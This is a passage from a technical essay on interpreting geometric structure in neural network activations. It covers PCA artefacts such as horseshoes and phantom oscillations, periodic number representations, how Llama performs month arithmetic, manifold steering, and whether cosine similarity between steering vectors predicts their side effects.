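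Statisticians call the result the *horseshoe effect*. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied it in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often the pair voted differently, then transformed it so that large distances counted for less. *Multidimensional scaling*, a relative of PCA that draws a map from a table of distances, put the members on two horseshoes, one for each party.

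To explain this, they modelled politicians evenly spaced along a line from left to right, with position x running from 0 to 1. The first two axes are approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first wave increases along almost the whole line, and the second rises to a peak in the middle and falls again. Plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe. If the similarity between years declines at the same rate, Karkada and colleagues' formulas produce the same two waves, so the arch of years is the same curve as the arch of politicians.

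The order along the horseshoe is real, in that members' positions mostly agreed with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, gave them on 20 important votes. Positions and scores disagreed for some relatively liberal Republicans. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each voted the liberal way on three of the 20, but never on the same bill, so they were far apart on the map.

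In the model, a politician's position on the line determines both coordinates. The second axis separates the middle of the line from both ends, so a researcher might mistake it for a separate trait, such as "moderation". A researcher can check for a horseshoe by sorting the inputs by the first axis and seeing whether the second rises and falls just once. A calendar circle looks different because December is as close to January as any other two neighbouring months are to each other.

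### Waves from random walks

PCA finds smooth curves even in a random walk. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a point that takes a random step at each moment. In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, the steps are almost orthogonal, so the squared distance between the point's positions at two moments is proportional to the number of steps between them. As with years, the geometry depends only on how far apart two points are in the sequence, and PCA again finds waves.

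The position along axis k is a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the walk. That axis accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first axis, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a *Lissajous curve*, the path of a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The first two axes give a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

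These shares give a participation ratio of only 2.5, although the walk has no preferred directions and each step goes in a new direction. A researcher should therefore expect a random walk to produce a path that seems to lie in two or three dimensions and whose coordinates are cosines with these shares of the variance.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then recorded the weights of a real image network, ResNet-50, during training. In the middle of training, the path of the weights strongly resembled a random walk, except that the first axis held more variance because the weights also drifted steadily in one direction.

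An activation's path through a transformer is also a sum of steps, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream. So a smooth curve from the first layer to the last might reflect only this accumulation. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* argues that someone who sees random-walk behaviour from layer to layer has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

These curves can coincide with real changes, so researchers need evidence from outside the plot. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to what transformers computed at successive stages of training. It notes that turning points in such plots can be Lissajous artefacts, and it treats the trend in its own plot as meaningful only because the trend matched changes in the models' error on unfamiliar inputs.

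### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they apply PCA to recordings over time, and Shinn (2023) named the result "phantom oscillations". In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that oscillating components appear whenever signals are smooth in time or space, or when similar signals are slightly shifted relative to one another. They add that PCA of ordinary photographs also produces waves, because nearby points tend to have similar brightness.

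*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts produce a wave. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), but neuron i responds earlier by a small amount τᵢ. Its response is approximately

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where aᵢ is the strength of the response. The first component is the bump. The second is its slope z′(t), which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, and so looks like one cycle of an oscillation. No neuron oscillates. The same could happen to a researcher who averages activations by token position when the relevant word comes slightly earlier in some sentences than in others. Lining up the responses before running PCA should shrink the second component if shifts are the cause.

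The components' frequencies provide another check. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that each phantom component has its own frequency and that lower frequencies explain more variance. The pattern was different in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which studied networks that learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division, as on a clock. In one network, the first two components both had frequency 35, and the next two both had frequency 8. Plotting components of the same frequency against each other gave circles, and mixing frequencies gave more complicated Lissajous curves.

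Smoothness can't explain why frequency 35 comes before 8. But a pair of components with equal frequencies doesn't establish a learned computation, because the months also produce such a pair, and that pair can come entirely from the text.

### Periodic numbers in every model trained on text

Numbers have no natural cycle, yet language models represent them with periodic components. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, the vectors that a model looks up before any layer processes them. To measure the component with period T among N numbers, they computed

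F = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πin/T)

where e(n) is the embedding of n and i is the square root of −1. For a period of 2, the sum is just e(0) − e(1) + e(2) − e(3) and so on, which is large if even and odd numbers have different average embeddings. The squared length of F is the *power* at that period, and a *Fourier spike* is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every text-trained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and word vectors from GloVe. They then replaced each number's embedding with a single value, how often the number appears in the training text, and the same spikes appeared. People write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 51 or 203, so these counts rise and fall at regular intervals. An embedding could show the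 spikes just by having a direction that tracks how common each number is.

A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read the remainder after dividing by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues scored their probes with Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Probe scores are percentages, where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect probe. The models compared each had about 300 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. At period 10, the transformer scored 85, which corresponds to naming the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent architecture, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe was at chance.

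### Why a large spike may not be readable

To explain this gap, Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about classes of numbers that have the same remainder when divided by T. Let Φ be the total power at frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. If T divides N, the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean is Φ/N. The power therefore measures how far apart the classes are on average, but not how widely the numbers in each class scatter around their mean.

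The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ is zero, no linear probe can classify the remainders better than chance.
- However large Φ has to be, there are embeddings with at least that much power for which no linear probe does more than slightly better than chance.

The first part is slightly too strong. Zero power means that the class means are equal, but a probe can sometimes use other differences between the classes. For example, if three even numbers have the values 0, 0 and 3, and three odd numbers all have the value 1, both means are 1. A probe that labels everything below 0.5 as even still gets five of the six right.

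The second part explains the LSTM. Here are three ways to embed the numbers 0 to 9, based on the construction in the proof:

| Embedding | Values for 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Best accuracy for even versus odd |
|---|---|---|
| No scatter | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 100% |
| Scatter along the same axis | 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, … | 60% |
| Scatter along another axis | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 10), (1, 10), … | 100% |

In each case, the means of the even and odd numbers are 1 apart, so the power at period 2 is the same. In the second embedding, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and a linear probe can cut that line only once. With 1,000 numbers, its best accuracy would be 50.1%. The third embedding has just as much scatter, but the scatter doesn't affect a probe that uses only the first coordinate.

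The second and third embeddings also have the same power at every other period, because power adds up all the coordinates and discards direction. Even the full Fourier spectrum therefore can't show whether a probe will work. The probe's success depends on the *within-class scatter* (the variation among numbers with the same remainder) in the directions that separate the class means.

In the LSTM, this scatter was 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest, and it hid the periodic signal. Fu and colleagues looked for the direction with the highest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them, and the LSTM's best ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections like those in a transformer reduced the factor of 8,569 to 1,048, and the probe's score rose from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10.

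### What makes the remainders readable

Fu and colleagues also changed the training text to see which information produces each pattern. In one version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the original number frequencies. A transformer trained on this text had almost the same Fourier spikes as one trained on the original, but probe accuracy fell to chance. The randomized version is a useful null model because it shows how large the spikes can get from number frequencies alone.

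In another version, they replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, which kept the sequences realistic but broke their connection with the surrounding words. The score at period 10 fell from 85 to 29. When they instead prevented the model from seeing more than one number at a time, the score fell to 45. Both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby therefore help make the last digit readable. In the unaltered model, probes for remainders after dividing by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance, so the high scores at 2, 5 and 10 don't come from a probe that can fit any pattern.

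Training on arithmetic can also make remainders readable from activations. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits split into three-digit tokens. To produce each token of the answer, the model had to add two groups of digits and any carry, then keep the remainder after dividing by 1,000. These models developed clear spikes at 2, 5 and 10, and probes recovered the corresponding remainders almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into a single token, the model never had to take a remainder. The spikes then varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the probes performed near chance.

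The number base also mattered. In models trained on addition in base 15, probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 being unlike 10 and 15, which are products of smaller numbers with no common factor. These models never saw ordinary text, so the popularity of round numbers can't explain their periods, and their geometry does reflect the task. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays can also show a periodic pattern without forming classes that a probe can separate.

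## Do models compute with the shapes found in their activations?

Interventions show that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converting 14 to February. It represents the months on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps round that circle from August. It does the addition using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. In other cases, such as counting the characters in a line of text, the shape that researchers first saw did lead them to the mechanism.

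### Moving a day round the circle

A ring in a plot could just be two unrelated one-dimensional features plotted against each other. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), a revision of the study that found the weekday and month rings in GPT-2, gives a test for this. A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while a text about one dog usually activates only one breed feature. A feature that can't be split this way is *irreducible*.

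The earlier square of French and English sentences is reducible because a sentence's language is independent of its sentiment. A circle of four equally common, evenly spaced seasons is also reducible, because its points are the corners of a square. A circle of seven days or twelve months is not reducible, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other, however the axes are turned.

Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. One is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) at the rotation that makes it smallest. The other is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band. They grouped the entries of GPT-2's SAEs into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and ranked the clusters by both scores combined. The weekday ring ranked 9th, the year ring 15th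 and the month ring 28th.

These scores describe only how activations are distributed. GPT-2's activations contain the rings, but it correctly answered 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, which is about as good as guessing. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, so the researchers ran their interventions on those two models.

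They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set that point to Thursday's position. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions, so no other trace of "Monday" at that token could interfere. For comparison, they copied either the top five components or the whole activation from a question about Thursday. The score was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative score means the intervention worked.

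In the early layers of both models, setting the point on the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than copying five components. A circle found by the SAE also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it scored −2.01, and the circle fitted to these questions scored −2.58. When Engels and colleagues used the same two circles in layer 6, the SAE's circle scored −2.32 and the fitted circle scored 0.03.

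This is good evidence that the models can read the day or month in the question from its position on the circle. It doesn't show that they rotate that position to find the answer. A model could instead read "Thursday" off the circle, look up its number and add 2. Both methods would give the same answer after the swap, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look at where the model combines the day with the number.

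### Finding where the model combines month and number

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study from the interpretability company Goodfire and four universities, does this for Llama-3.1-8B with distributed alignment search (DAS). The questions concern months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=" serve as a comparison. For the months, the search works like this:

1. The researchers write down the quantities that a model might use: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer.
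2. They choose one of these quantities, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
3. They pair up questions that the model answers correctly, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October", and work out what should happen if the chosen quantity came from the other question. With the starting month swapped, the first question becomes "two months after October", so the model should say December.
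4. They start with k perpendicular directions and, while the model processes the first question, replace the activation's components along those directions with the ones from the second question.
5. They measure how far the model's output is from the predicted answer, adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce the error, and repeat. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. They test the final directions on pairs that they held back. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

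If the columns of a matrix R are the k directions, the swap in step 4 is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two questions. Suppose k is 1, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (4, −3) and (3, 4). Their components along the direction are 0 and 5, so the swap gives (4, −3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1). The part of h₁ at right angles to the direction hasn't changed.

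The researchers trained on 3,584 pairs per task, tested on 512, and tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for the other tasks. These are the best scores in layer 18 at the last token, just before and just after the layer's MLP:

| Task | Starting value, before MLP | Amount added, before MLP | Answer, after MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
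| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Before the MLP in layer 18, the starting month and the number to add are both available and can be changed separately. After it, the score for swapping the starting month falls by about 80 points, but swapping the answer now works. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP. In ordinary addition the two inputs are harder to separate, but the answer appears at the same place.

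### The missing circle

If the model rotated around the month circle in layer 18, the answer's position on that circle should be visible there. The researchers looked for it with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found the starting month's circle at the month's own token throughout the model. At the last token, where the answer appears, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

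That alone is weak evidence, since the probe searches only the top five principal components and a circle with little variance could lie outside them. Swapping activations between tasks is a better test. The researchers ran the model on "6+8=" and copied its layer 18 activation into a question about months, but only within the subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks. If layer 18 holds a sum, the later layers should map 14 to the second month of the following year. The model did answer "February". Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, the swaps succeeded about as often as the unaltered model answers correctly.

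The reverse swap revealed the intermediate sum. When the researchers copied the activation from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Over 60% of such swaps gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model name a month. The extra 100 may appear because the copied subspace doesn't specify the hundreds digit, which questions about months never involve.

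These swaps also explain why the month circle is missing. "Three months after June" and "eleven months after October" both have the answer September, which has only one place on a month circle. But when the researchers copied the activations from these two questions into a sum, they got different numbers, 9 and 21. At layer 18, the model hasn't yet reduced the sum to a month.

The model can also answer with the wrong month even when it gets the sum right. Among the questions about months that it answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps still revealed the correct sum.

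The model's errors also suggest that it does not use rotation. It correctly answered every question about months when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the count went past December. Rotation would make both kinds of question equally easy. The difference depends on how the questions are worded, though. In the earlier study, the closely related Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months, and more than half of those went past December.

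### Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10

The model represents the sum with a set of circles. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point when T is 10. On a month circle, with a period of 12, both 2 and 14 lie at 60 degrees. On a circle of period 10, 2 lies at 72 degrees and 14 at 144, so the model can tell them apart.

The researchers trained probes to read these positions from layer 18 during plain sums, and succeeded for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Text statistics alone can produce such periods, so the researchers also used the same probes to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", they moved the sum from 7 to 6 on every relevant circle, which should change the answer from July to June. On average, the targeted answers became much more likely in every task.

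Those changes had to be large. The researchers made the circles ten times their natural size, and steering still largely failed on some individual questions, such as "three months after January". They conclude that these features alone may not fully determine what later layers do.

Better evidence comes from the neurons that produce the circles. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 whose vectors kept at least 0.4 of their length when projected onto the subspace that DAS had found for the answers to plain sums. They found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP. The same search on the other tasks found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

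This table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers set neurons in that MLP to zero. The first three rows cover questions that add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Unaltered | The 28 set to zero | All the others set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

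Removing 28 neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the thousands of others in the layer. Accuracy stayed above chance without the 28, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and its vector points into the plane of the circle with the same period. Together, the neurons for each period push the activation towards the right point on that circle. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and setting just those two to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

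The neurons' design suits this task because each one multiplies two weighted sums of its input, and multiplication can be used to add angles, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting value and another that depends mainly on the number to add. The researchers suggest that this split helps the model combine the two inputs, but they didn't work out a full formula for every neuron.

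*Arithmetic in the Wild* therefore refutes the idea that this model answers these questions by rotating around the month circle. It is consistent with the finding that the starting month lies on a circle and that moving it along the circle changes the answer, because the model still has to read the starting month from somewhere. Circles also matter to the calculation, but they are different from the calendar circle that dominates the plots. The researchers found these circles by first locating the calculation and then studying the geometry there.

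The case is weakest for weekdays. Copying weekday activations into plain sums gave numbers that were too large by 4, as if Monday were 5, while steering worked best when Saturday was counted as 0. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. But the neuron results don't depend on the numbering. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

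### Counting the characters in a line

Geometry was a better guide in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, it must keep track of how many characters the current line contains.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the activations for different character counts lie along a curve in a few dimensions. The model builds up the count from the lengths of the tokens, and attention heads then "twist" the curve. In a toy version, the current count and the line width are two points on one circle, and rotating the count forward by five characters makes the points coincide exactly when the line has five characters left. A later step can then use a flat boundary to decide whether to break the line. The researchers also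 tested their account with causal interventions. Unlike the month circle, the curve of counts is a shape that the model transforms step by step to reach its answer.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the layer 5 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that three principal components explained 96.8% of the variance among the averages. In those three dimensions, the averages trace a helix as the count rises. Removing the three dimensions sharply increased the error in placing line breaks at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

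This random baseline is easy to beat because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the activation. Three directions with as much variance as the helix, but unrelated to the count, would be a fairer control.

### Training a model towards an ideal shape

Todd and colleagues also tested whether making the geometry tidier would improve the answers. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of questions that involved adding as many as 95 months. They then trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, on questions whose sums were at most 24. Ordinary training on the correct answers raised accuracy across all the questions to 71.9%.

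A second adapter was trained to pull the average activation in layer 18, for each starting month and each number to add, towards an ideal position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. This raised accuracy to 73.3% without any training signal from the answers. In the line-breaking task, training towards an ideal helix cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training.

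Todd and colleagues found that tidying the model's circles did little to correct its mistakes. When they copied the improved positions on the circles from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size also had almost no effect. Copying the improved helix cut the line-breaking error only to 12.9. But copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most on the month questions recovered most of the gain.

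So the training helped mainly through changes outside the circles it targeted. The adapter sits in an early layer, and adjusting it to move those circles can also change much else that later layers use. Todd and colleagues call the training's success a functional validation of the earlier accounts of month arithmetic and counting. It does show that those accounts point to a useful training target, but the copying experiment, a more direct test, shows that tidier circles are not enough.

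### Does following the curve beat a straight line?

Ordinary steering adds a fixed direction, so it moves activations in a straight line. If the activations for a set of answers lie on a curve, the line leaves the curve and may pass through points that the model never produces. Two studies compare steering along a straight line with steering along the curve. Both come from Goodfire and share several authors with the month and line-break studies, so these studies aren't independent checks on one another.

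In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) worked with layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted another curve to the model's natural output probabilities. They moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and recorded the output at each step.

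Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight route, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the distance between each output p and the nearest point q on the curve of natural outputs:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

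This is 0 for identical distributions and 0.35 between a certain answer and an even split between that answer and another. Accumulated over the whole route, the distances were:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved route was better by a factor of about 2.8, but much of this advantage comes from its design. It passes through or near the average activation for Wednesday, so the model should output "Wednesday" there. The straight route has no such waypoints, and between opposite days it passes near the centre of the circle, which favours no day. A route made of straight segments between the same averages would show how much the smooth curve itself adds. The two routes also end at the same activation, so the curved route has no advantage if the only goal is to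 make the model output "Thursday".

In the more informative reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through the natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to follow the activation curve. The paths they found matched the curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, against 0.24. They confined the search to 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, which would have made a match somewhat easier.

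They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves in a network trained to predict video of a car in a valley. But here they calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations, so the two curves were bound to agree closely. The predicted pictures are better evidence. Halfway along the straight route, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while the curved route moved it smoothly up the hill.

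None of this shows that the model moves along the curve when it calculates. By layer 28 of 32, the model has already converted the sum to a month, and the month circle has reappeared at the last token. Wurgaft and colleagues show that the last few layers turn positions on that circle into sensible answers. This is compatible with the model having reached the answer by addition.

Following the curve is more clearly useful in practice when a straight route changes something that should stay fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution's mean and spread. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay on a curve.

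The researchers then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Moving straight towards the average activation for 700 shifted the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100. A third method, which used the geometry of a set of probes instead of the activations, also kept the spread stable, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

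The model doesn't follow the curve when it changes its own predictions, either. Sarfati and colleagues gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched the mean to 700. The predicted mean moved quickly, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. A wide spread is a reasonable response to conflicting evidence, so the wide predictions from straight-line steering may be ones the model would also make without steering.

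## Does the angle between two directions predict what happens when one is changed?

The angle between two directions only weakly predicts what happens when one is changed. In tests on four language models, the cosine between two steering directions gave some indication of whether steering along one would raise or lower the behaviour associated with the other, but almost none of the size of the change. Researchers still often treat orthogonal directions as independent and closely aligned ones as interchangeable. Neither inference accounts for the later layers, which determine how a change to an activation affects the output.

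### Two vectors and a gradient

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector u to an activation and watches one output score, such as the logit of a word. The score's *gradient*, g, lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate of the activation. To first order,

change in score ≈ g · u

The effect depends on the length of u and its angle with g. The angle between u and some other steering vector doesn't appear in the formula, so two vectors can be orthogonal and have the same effect, or be closely aligned and have opposite effects:

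| Vectors | Cosine between them | Gradient | Changes in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | 0.32 and −0.32 |

In the second row, the large shared coordinate has no effect on the score, as in the earlier example of similar activations with different predictions. Real steering vectors can also have components that don't affect the output. Researchers usually compute these vectors as the difference between average activations on two sets of inputs, and part of that difference may have no effect on later layers.

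How much the angle reveals depends on how well a steering vector lines up with the gradient of its own behaviour. Let c be the cosine between behaviour B's steering vector and B's gradient, and let r be the cosine between the steering vectors for A and B. The cosine between A's vector and B's gradient, which determines the side effect on B, can then be anything from

rc − √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) to rc + √((1 − r²)(1 − c²))

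If c is 1, the range shrinks to the single value r, so the angle between the steering vectors fully determines the side effect. If c is 0.5 and the steering vectors are orthogonal, the range runs from −0.87 to 0.87. When r and c are both positive, a positive side effect is certain only if r² + c² is greater than 1. The middle of the range is rc, though, so a positive cosine still makes a positive side effect more likely if nothing else is known.

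In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, c is 1 by design, because the network reads and writes each feature along the same direction. Language models may use different directions for reading and writing. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares directions that detect a property with a direction used to intervene on the model. Two detection directions each separated "fake" from "real" items almost perfectly, but their cosines with the intervention direction were 0.12 and −0.06. The cosine between the two detection directions was 0.11, so even directions that detect the same property can be nearly orthogonal.

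### Steering one behaviour and measuring another

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether angles predict side effects in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, hallucination and favouring immediate rewards. Each behaviour's direction was the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. The models chose between two answers to each question, and a behaviour's score was the average probability of the answer that shows it.

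Raj steered along the vector for each of seven behaviours and measured how the scores for the other six changed, which gives 42 ordered pairs. Repeating this at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements. The added vector was always 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer, so varying steering strength couldn't explain the differences in effect.

Raj computed the rank correlation between cosine and side effect separately for each model and depth, then averaged the 28 results. The overall average was 0.290, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.214 to 0.372. To test whether this could be chance, Raj reassigned the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways. No other labelling gave as high an average as the true one, so the p-value was 1 in 5,040, the smallest this test can give.

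The relationship is real but weak. If cosines and side effects both followed bell curves centred on zero, then with a correlation of this strength their signs would agree about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero. Raj concludes that geometry carries some information about the direction of a side effect but doesn't determine its size. The conclusion about size is right, but the difference between 0.290 and 0.042 needn't mean that the angle is especially informative about sign. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a signed correlation of 0.29 implies an unsigned one of only about 0.08, so both figures are compatible with a single weak relationship.

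The correlations are also weak partly because each pair of directions has only one cosine, while the side effects can depend on which direction is steered. For example, steering for sycophancy might increase hallucination without the reverse being true. Differences between layers also help explain the weak correlations. Side effects averaged about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the models, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths, even though the relative steering strength was the same at every depth. Measurement noise would also have lowered the correlations, since the changes were only about one percentage point.

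The directions mattered. At the strengths Raj selected for practical use, the vectors changed their own behaviours' scores by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length changed them by almost nothing. But the cosine between two vectors did not predict how applying one would affect the other's behaviour.

The angle between the directions for two behaviours can also differ between layers of the same model. *ORBIT* (2026), which studies steering for several attributes at once, reports that the same pair of attribute vectors can be nearly orthogonal in one layer and strongly opposed in another. Steering at a different layer therefore changes the interference between them but does not remove it.

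*PERSONA* (2026) reported a more favourable result. Its vectors for personality traits were approximately orthogonal. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" were positively correlated, and, as expected from the sign, steering towards "nervous" also made the model more careless. The increase in carelessness was 18% of the increase in nervousness. But this is one pair of traits, and whether 18% is a large effect depends on how much carelessness the user can tolerate.

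### Does a similar vector do the same job?

Raj compared vectors for different behaviours, whereas Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared vectors that were all meant to make a model perform the same task. These were *function vectors*, each calculated as the average difference between activations on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without them. For example, adding the antonym vector to the activations on a prompt without examples can make the model give the opposite of a word.

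Nadaf extracted vectors for 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses, in base and chat versions of three models. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf used the vector from each template on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task, or 4,032 over all tasks and models. If aligned vectors are interchangeable, pairs with a higher cosine similarity should transfer better.

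The cosine hardly helped predict transfer accuracy. The task a pair came from explained between 40% and 59% of the variance on its own, depending on the model, and adding the cosine to the regression raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the task left about half of the variance unexplained, so the cosine could have added much more.

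The regression assumes that the cosine has the same slope in every task. In the base version of Llama, the correlations within tasks ranged from −0.51 to 0.28, with an average of 0.007. The cosine may therefore have been informative in some tasks, but without the transfer results, a user couldn't know whether a higher cosine predicted better or worse transfer.

How well a vector worked on its own template predicted its accuracy on other templates much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 in the six models. Most failures to transfer came from vectors that worked poorly even on their own template.

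Nadaf also counts a pair as a disagreement between geometry and behaviour if its cosine is above 0.80 and its transfer accuracy is below 0.40, and finds thousands of these cases when each pair is examined at many layers. That count overstates the problem because the threshold ignores how accurate the vectors are on their own templates. In the base version of Llama, vectors for the colours of objects had an accuracy of 0.357 on their own templates and 0.365 on others. Pairs with that transfer accuracy and a cosine above 0.80 would count as disagreements even though accuracy did not fall in transfer.

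### How pooling produced a correlation of −0.572

An earlier, smaller study by Nadaf had seemed to show that similar vectors transfer worse. It used three tasks in Llama-3.1-8B: giving antonyms, capitalising words and reversing the sentiment of a sentence. Eight templates and 16 layers gave 2,688 pairs. In the base model, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572.

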